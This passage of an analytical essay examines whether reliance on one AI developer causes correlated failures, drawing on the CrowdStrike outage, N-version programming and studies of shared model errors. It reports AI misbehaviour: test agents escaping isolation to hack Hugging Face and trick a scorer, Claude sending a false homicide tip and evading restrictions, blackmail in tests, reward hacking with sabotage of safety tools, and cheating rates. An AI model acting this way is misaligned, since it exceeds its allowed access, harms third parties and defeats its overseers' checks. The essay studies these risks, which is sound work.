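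The CrowdStrike outage supports parts of both positions. Differences in security software are one reason more than 99% of Windows machines kept working, as Schneier's point about antivirus programs would suggest. But organisations that had standardised on Falcon had removed that difference among their own machines. The outage also supports Geer's distinction between redundancy and diversity, since a spare Windows computer running Falcon could crash for the same reason as the one it was meant to replace. Under his proposed limit, no more than half of a hospital's computers would have run Windows, so the faulty file would have left at least half working.

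Charney's argument applies less well to the CrowdStrike outage. Slammer slowed healthy machines by flooding their shared network, so limiting the number of infected computers gave the rest little protection. A computer that crashed because of Falcon did not disrupt the computers around it, so running a different security product on half the machines would have been much better than running Falcon on all of them.

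The objection about weak points remains strong for break-ins, because an intruder needs only one way into a mixed network. But a hospital can often keep working through an outage if some of its machines survive. Adding a second product can therefore make a break-in more likely and a total outage less likely.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed that organisations avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a single product but automatically varying its copies, so that one attack is less likely to work on all of them. Microsoft had already announced a version of this idea for Windows Vista in 2006, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). But scrambling the layout of a program's code mainly hinders attackers who need to know it. It would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes, because every sensor would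 still have looked for an item that was not there.

Splitting the market among several suppliers does not necessarily reduce the average damage either. Suppose one security firm protects 10 million computers and has a 2% chance each year of crashing them all. On average, 200,000 computers crash per year. If five equally careful firms protect 2 million each and fail independently, the average is still 200,000. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises from 2% to 9.6%, as with five AI developers, but a typical outage is a fifth as large.

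The case for splitting the market therefore depends on large outages doing disproportionate harm, which they often do. If one airline stops flying, its competitors can carry some of its passengers, but not if they have stopped flying too. Splitting the market doesn't help if smaller suppliers are so much less careful that their extra outages outweigh the benefit, which was Schneier's worry about splitting expertise between systems.

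### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike repaired the immediate fault within weeks. It added the missing check to the sensor on 25 July 2024, corrected the number of inputs and began testing every new rule before release. It also introduced staged releases for rule files, let customers choose when and where to install them, and hired two outside firms to review its code. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, customers received about $60 million in credits, just over 1% of Parametrix's estimate of Fortune 500 losses.

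Reducing dependence on kernel access was harder. In its 2024 analysis, CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without kernel access. In November 2024, Microsoft announced that it would help security firms run more of their software outside the kernel, and in mid-2025 it began giving some of them early access to the necessary tools. In 2025 it also released a Windows feature that can download repairs to a machine that fails to start, to reduce the need for technicians to visit each computer.

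Official action was more limited. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta's slow recovery but had closed the case by mid-2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which lets regulators oversee critical technology suppliers to financial firms, began to apply in January 2025, but legislators had passed it in 2022, before the outage.

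Two years after the outage, companies were still disputing who should pay for the losses. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Homesite's $5 million share of United's losses, after seven other insurers had paid. Homesite replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

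### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers can also affect many customers at once. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for thousands of products without anyone installing anything. As with Falcon, a few critical services could depend heavily on a model even if its share of the overall market is small. Several tests could also miss the same fault in a model if they all rested on the same mistaken assumption.

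A hosted model could be easier to repair than Falcon was. If the developer has kept the previous version, it can switch its servers back, and no technician has to visit a hospital with a recovery key. Customers who run their own copies would each have to replace them.

A fault in an AI model could be much harder to notice. CrowdStrike's mistake produced millions of blue screens, and the company withdrew the file in 78 minutes. A model that had become slightly worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations would still give fluent answers, and a staged release might not reveal the problem if the first users could not tell that the answers were wrong. Restoring the old model would not reverse decisions people had already made on the faulty model's advice.

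CrowdStrike's customers could delete the file and restart their computers, but switching back to an earlier model cannot undo a catastrophe.

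## How one AI developer's mistake spreads

An AI developer can introduce a mistake, or catch one, at every stage of its work on a model. A mistake made months before release can reach every product that runs on the model, and it can pass to the next model if the developer uses the first to build it.

### From training to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewards can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. If a reward measures the wrong thing, training will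 push the model towards the wrong behaviour.

| Stage | How a mistake enters or spreads | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the text teaches unwanted behaviour | Filtering the data or adding better examples |
| Reward | The score favours answers that only look good | Checking how high-scoring answers earned their score |
| Evaluation | No test covers the fault | Testers who can block a release on judgment alone |
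| Release | Every user gets the new model at once | A staged release, with the old model kept ready |
| Serving code | A bug spoils the answers of a sound model | Constant checks on live answers |
| Products | Other companies build on the model without seeing what changed | Their own tests, or a second supplier |
| Successor models | The faulty model helps write the next one's code, data or tests | Review by people, or by a model that does not share the fault |

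A fault in training data may go unnoticed until someone tests for its effects. In Anthropic's tests, for example, some Claude models tried blackmail. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic changed its safety training, and every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

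A developer's checks can share a blind spot, as CrowdStrike's did. If four checks each miss 20% of faults, only 0.16% of faults get past all four and reach users when the misses are independent, but 20% do when all four checks miss the same faults.

### A reward that favoured flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

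The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model then passed its release tests despite the fault. Automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

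That user trial was a poor test for this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its advice is good.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users noticed the problem quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also watching early usage, and by Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

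The model was therefore easy to fix, but any decisions people had made on its advice were harder to undo. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the numerical results look good. That commitment would have given the expert testers' doubts more weight.

### Worse answers and no answers

A properly trained model can still give bad answers if the software that runs it has a bug. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. The problem looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic traced it to three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another was a configuration error that corrupted the model's output. The third was in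 a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic's status notice, quoted in Willison (2025), dates the problem from 5 August to 4 September. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests at first, and the notice places the growth in the last week. When a bug makes a small share of answers somewhat worse, it looks like bad luck to each person affected.

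Anthropic was still finding affected models on 12 September, when its *Model output quality* (2025) added the older Claude Opus 3 to the list. The company closed the incident on 17 September.

The bugs also reached customers who did not buy from Anthropic directly. McAllister (2025) explains in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* that Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A timeline by FAUN.dev shows that the routing fix was complete on Google's platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. A company that bought Claude from two cloud suppliers was still exposed to the same developer's mistakes through both.

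Claude runs on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The compiler bug affected only Google's chips, so using three kinds limited the damage. But Anthropic also had to keep three systems equivalent, and the mix of chips probably made the faults harder to recognise, because two people asking the same question could get answers of different quality.

Anthropic could fix all three bugs by correcting its software. The trained models were sound, so the bugs could affect later models only if someone trained those models on the bad answers.

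An outage is easier to notice than a slightly worse answer. In early 2026, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store after the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the service then failed repeatedly. Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, logged 1,952 from American users in 24 hours, not counting affected users who didn't report a problem. Many users had an obvious substitute in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which were second and fourth in the same ranking, but a company whose software sent every request to Claude could not switch as easily.

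A service can also disappear without any technical failure. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. Anthropic understood that the government believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Otherwise unrelated products built on Fable 5 would all have lost it on the same day.

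### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to break into the company. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several faults that combined. Many of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. The service that supplied them with software also had security flaws unknown to OpenAI, which the agents used to reach the internet.

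Training had also gone wrong for the internal research model behind most of the activity. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics in the test.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from the same account and from OpenAI's technical report.

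| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for others in a shared software service | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team noticed one of them doing so | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
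| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion | Had not yet connected it with its own agents |
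| 19–21 July | An alert exposed an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, made the connection and disclosed it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Nearly eight weeks passed between an internal team's observation and the alert of 19 July, which came three days after Hugging Face published its own report.

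OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The repair in early July is the clearest sign that a fault can move from a developer's systems into a model. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the agents' message board, but the research model's agents created a new board by a different route a day after testing resumed. The repair had not changed the model, which had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available. Nobody has shown that this training caused the second episode, though. According to The Decoder, the independent evaluator METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether the behaviour can be traced to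 particular training runs.

Two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly assumed that the scorer checked how they had found their answers. Many already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

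More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Nearly all ran the same model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of copies of one model are therefore a poor check on each other, although some agents declined to take part and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

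The investigation mostly covered 7–13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators, who took no payment, say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

Hugging Face could reverse only part of the damage. Agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If the agents had altered them, the mistake could have affected other developers who download from the site.

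OpenAI locked away the research model and postponed its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August. It now requires the monitoring software to run whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have ended the test because of the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, if they had rated the alert severe enough.

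### False tips and other actions on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment and hacked real companies (Fortune, 2026). These were smaller than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

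Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, sent sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required payment or permission, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

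On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model used a form to send a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

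Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police had not known about the tip until then. A convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person for much of that period.

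Anthropic found these cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. It then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian report Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. This prevents a repeat in internal tests, but customers use Claude on the live internet. Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing its training, because in most of the cases Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

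None of the faults at OpenAI or Anthropic caused a catastrophe, and all of them became public. They are a poor guide to how often developers make mistakes, because outsiders can't count the mistakes a company never noticed or never disclosed. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies' own accounts, so a developer that published nothing would look safer than either of them.

### How later models inherit a fault

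Flaws pass from one model to the next most simply when a developer reuses the data, rewards and test tasks that contain them. OpenAI also uses existing models to write some of the ideal answers in its training data, so another model can learn their bad habits.

Inherited mistakes become harder to trace when models do the development work. In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developer intends, could undermine that research. Such a model could also introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or into the training of future models.

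The prospectus adds that Claude models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that any of this has happened. But Anthropic is best placed to know how much of the work Claude does.

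A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 makes the warning more plausible. It examined reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, in an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although it had not been trained to do any of these things. A flaw in one reward had led to behaviour that could make the flaw harder to find. The study does not show that Claude's released versions behave this way.

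Sabotaged or merely weakened tests would make a fault much more likely to survive from one model to the next. Suppose a fault passes from each model to its successor unless the developer catches it, and the developer has a 90% chance of catching it each time. The chance that it survives three rounds of checks is 0.1%. If the faulty model helps write the tests, and this lowers the chance of catching the fault to 50% each time, the chance that it survives rises to 12.5%.

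Blackmail has disappeared from Anthropic's tests, which suggests that new models do not always inherit the flaws of earlier ones. But passing one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model with a perfect score on the blackmail test, and it also sent the false murder tip.

A developer can stop an inherited fault by having people review what a model contributes, or by going back to an earlier model and retraining from there. Both become more expensive as models do more of the work. OpenAI needed about a day to put the old GPT-4o back into ChatGPT, but a developer removing an inherited fault would first have to know which code, data and tests the faulty model had helped produce. It would need to have kept those records before anyone suspected a problem.

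## Whether separate developers fail separately

A second developer protects against the first one's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. No frontier developer has caused a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from smaller failures, such as bugs in different people's programs and wrong answers from different companies' models.

### Programs that different people wrote

Software engineers faced this question long before AI developers did. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

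In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

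Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in just over 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

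In some pairs, one program failed in nearly every case where the other did. A program from California failed in 97 cases, and one from Virginia failed in 94 of them. The Virginia program failed in only 0.23% of all cases, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

Local teaching doesn't explain the overlap, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. Some were easy mistakes to make. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees.

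Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the mistakes that survive are more likely to be shared. If this also happens in AI, each company's safety tests would improve its models but leave many of the flaws they share with other companies' models.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, not that extra versions were useless.

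Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was that many programs needed the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle running through all three, which can be larger.

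Programs in all three languages made this kind of mistake, and changing the agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. OpenAI's Codex was an exception, since none of its 11 admitted programs failed.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting could not remove a mistake that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. These figures would fit if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, because 31% of all possible groups contain at least two of those 18.

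### Whether language models give the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

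Models from the same company made the same errors more often than other models did, but accuracy could matter more than the company. In the 71-model set, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that this rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the larger set, where they could also compare the models' underlying designs, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared design 8.

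Researchers have not settled why better models agree more when they are wrong. Part of the reason may be the kind of questions they still miss. Weak models miss many ordinary questions and their wrong answers vary, while strong models mostly miss questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, so they are likely to give the same answers. But Kim and colleagues also think that newer models that look different may be converging in their outputs. If so, a second developer could become a less independent backup as the technology improves.

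One pair of models can agree more often than another when both models are wrong, yet share fewer errors overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 16% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 6% and give the same wrong answer on four fifths of those. The weak pair then shares errors on 5.3% of all questions and the strong pair on 4.8%.

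*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) compared the confident errors of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, counting an error as confident if the model kept giving the same answer when asked repeatedly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong answer on 10, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 also shared 10 of 14 wrong answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 with Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model, though the Opus result was not statistically significant. With so few shared errors, a handful of faulty questions could change the result, and all four models disagreed with the answer key on six of the 46.

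Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

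That goes a little too far, because the vote did much better than the average model, which scored about 75%, although it did worse than the best one. Fifteen independent models with the same scores would have reached about 98% by voting, so shared errors lowered the group's score by about 14 points. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence of useful variety than it seems, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

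The same study grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that models of similar ability grouped together more than models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on at least about 80% of questions.

### How much of the agreement comes from the questions

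Models can fail together just because some questions are harder than others. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models answered questions about how short texts relate to each other. On one of three tests, all 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such question on average. Uneven difficulty alone could explain this result, so it does not show that the models share a particular flaw.

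Some questions tend to lead models to the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this in a study of 38 models on ten tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strong this tendency was on each question, then measured how much more the pair agreed than it would predict. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged about 0.17 for pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for pairs whose writing differed most.

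The excess of shared errors is real but much smaller than it appears in Kim and colleagues' raw figures. It was about half as large for the most different pairs of models as for the most similar, so independence between models is a matter of degree. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious measure, did not by itself predict shared errors.

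Controlling for tempting wrong answers helps researchers find out why models fail together. But a second model doesn't help as a backup if it fails on the same question, even if it fails because the question was difficult, so the raw overlap in failures matters too.

Numerical estimates allow another way to measure the overlap. If every pair among n estimates has errors with correlation r, and the errors are equally large on average, the average of all n is as good as the average of this many independent estimates:

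n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.7. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest.

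The overlap was even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but excluding the suspect questions barely changed the result.

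### When firms rely on the same model

Shared errors can make a group of customers worse off even if the model they share is better than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two hiring firms. Each firm can use its own human recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm is each firm's best choice regardless of what the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both used recruiters.

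The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first has a less accurate ranking.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its ranking. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. This model always meets both conditions.

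| What the firms use | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 1.241 each |
| One uses the algorithm | 1.277 for that firm, 1.229 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 each |

Each of two firms gains by switching from its own recruiter to a shared hiring algorithm, whether or not the other has switched, but once both switch, they are worse off than before. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm but 11.6% with separate recruiters, because the second recruiter sometimes spots someone the first overlooked.

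The loss in this example is small, and it can be smaller in others. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case with three firms in which the average value is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and another with two firms in which the loss is about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another it can be an advantage. But the theorem shows that dependence on a single AI model could cause a loss even if the model never breaks down and every customer was right to choose it.

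Buying from different developers reduces the risk of correlated failure only if their models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes.

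### What developers have in common

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%. If the observed share is 3%, the ratio is 3.

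Some groups of models trained on exactly the same examples from credit and census data, while others trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing examples generally raised the score, with some exceptions. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so the difference would not have shown up in each model's error rate.

Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes, had mixed effects on whether models failed together. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on CLIP, a shared foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned the peculiarities of the same small collection of photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training protected against this. In tests on text, two ways of adapting a shared model gave similar scores for failing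 together, although one changed less than 0.1% of the model's parameters and the other changed all of them.

The number of parts that systems share is therefore a poor guide to whether they will fail together. These experiments also used small models and narrow tasks, and some compared models doing different jobs, so they cannot show how much leading developers' systems have in common.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when models trained on the same data will share a blind spot. Sometimes a model fails because of random choices during training, and retraining it with different random choices can fix the problem. But if the data contains no examples of some rare case, every model trained on it may fail there, even after retraining. If a case makes up one in a thousand examples, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample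 of 5,000 only 0.7%. More data therefore reduces the risk of a shared blind spot, but adding a second developer who uses the same data may not.

AI developers share much more than data:

| Common cause | How developers could fail together |
|---|---|
| Data | Models that learn from much of the same public text can share its gaps and errors |
| Architecture | Similar designs can have the same weaknesses |
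| Training methods | If several developers reward answers that users like, all their models may learn to flatter |
| Imitation of rivals | A model trained on a competitor's outputs can copy its mistakes as well as its skills |
| Staff | Researchers who change employers take methods and beliefs about safety with them |
| Chips | A fault in a common chip or its software could spoil several developers' models or services |
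| Cloud suppliers | Competitors that rent from the same supplier can lose their services together |

Researchers have measured some effects of shared data and architecture, but the case for the other causes of correlated failure rests mostly on reasoning about how they would work and on individual examples. For instance, Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic rents computing power from Google, one of its main competitors, but these facts don't show how often the companies will fail together.

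The causes also lead to different harms. A cloud failure could take down several AI services at once, but it would not make a well-behaved model dangerous. A shared mistake about how to make AI safe could lead several companies to release dangerous systems that pass each other's tests.

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents may reflect a common weakness in how developers test agents, since neither company had isolated its agents properly. But OpenAI's incident was far larger, so the same general weakness can lead to very different outcomes.

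### Where developers differ

Other tests show large differences in how models behave. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
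| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results suggest that agents built with current technology can differ in how often they cheat. If one developer can get the rate below 1%, others can probably reduce theirs too. But a model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. The rates for Google's two models differ almost as much as the highest and lowest rates in the table, so a customer could reduce cheating more by changing models within one company than by changing companies.

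Different rates do not show that models fail independently. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated independently when given the same tasks, both would cheat together about 0.5% of the time. If Flash cheated every time Astra did, both would cheat together 0.8% of the time. The rates in the table would be the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare the models run by run on the same tasks.

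Knight and Leveson's experiment included this kind of overlap. Two programs contained the same mistake about points on a straight line, which made one fail 231 times and the other 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did. Anyone who saw only the totals might have thought their failures were unrelated.

The same mistake can also make programs fail on different cases. Four of the 27 students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves. This mistake made each of their programs fail at least 71 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Likewise, two AI developers could use the same flawed training method and have it cause failures in different situations or at different times.

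### From test answers to catastrophes

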